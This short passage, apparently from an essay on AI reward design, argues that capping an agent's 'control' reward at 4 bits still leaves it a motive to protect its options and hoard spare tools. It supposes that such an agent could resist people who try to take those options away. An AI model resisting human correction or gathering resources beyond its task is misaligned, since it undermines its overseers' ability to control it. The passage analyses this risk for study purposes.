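Designers could make a control reward more like play by letting it fade or by capping it. If the reward stops growing at 4 bits, which corresponds to 16 options, the agent has no direct reason to seek more. But it still has a reason to protect the options it has, which could lead it to resist people who try to take them away. It might also collect spares in case some fail. If each tool has a 10% chance of breaking, an agent that wants to be 99.9% sure of having one that works needs three.
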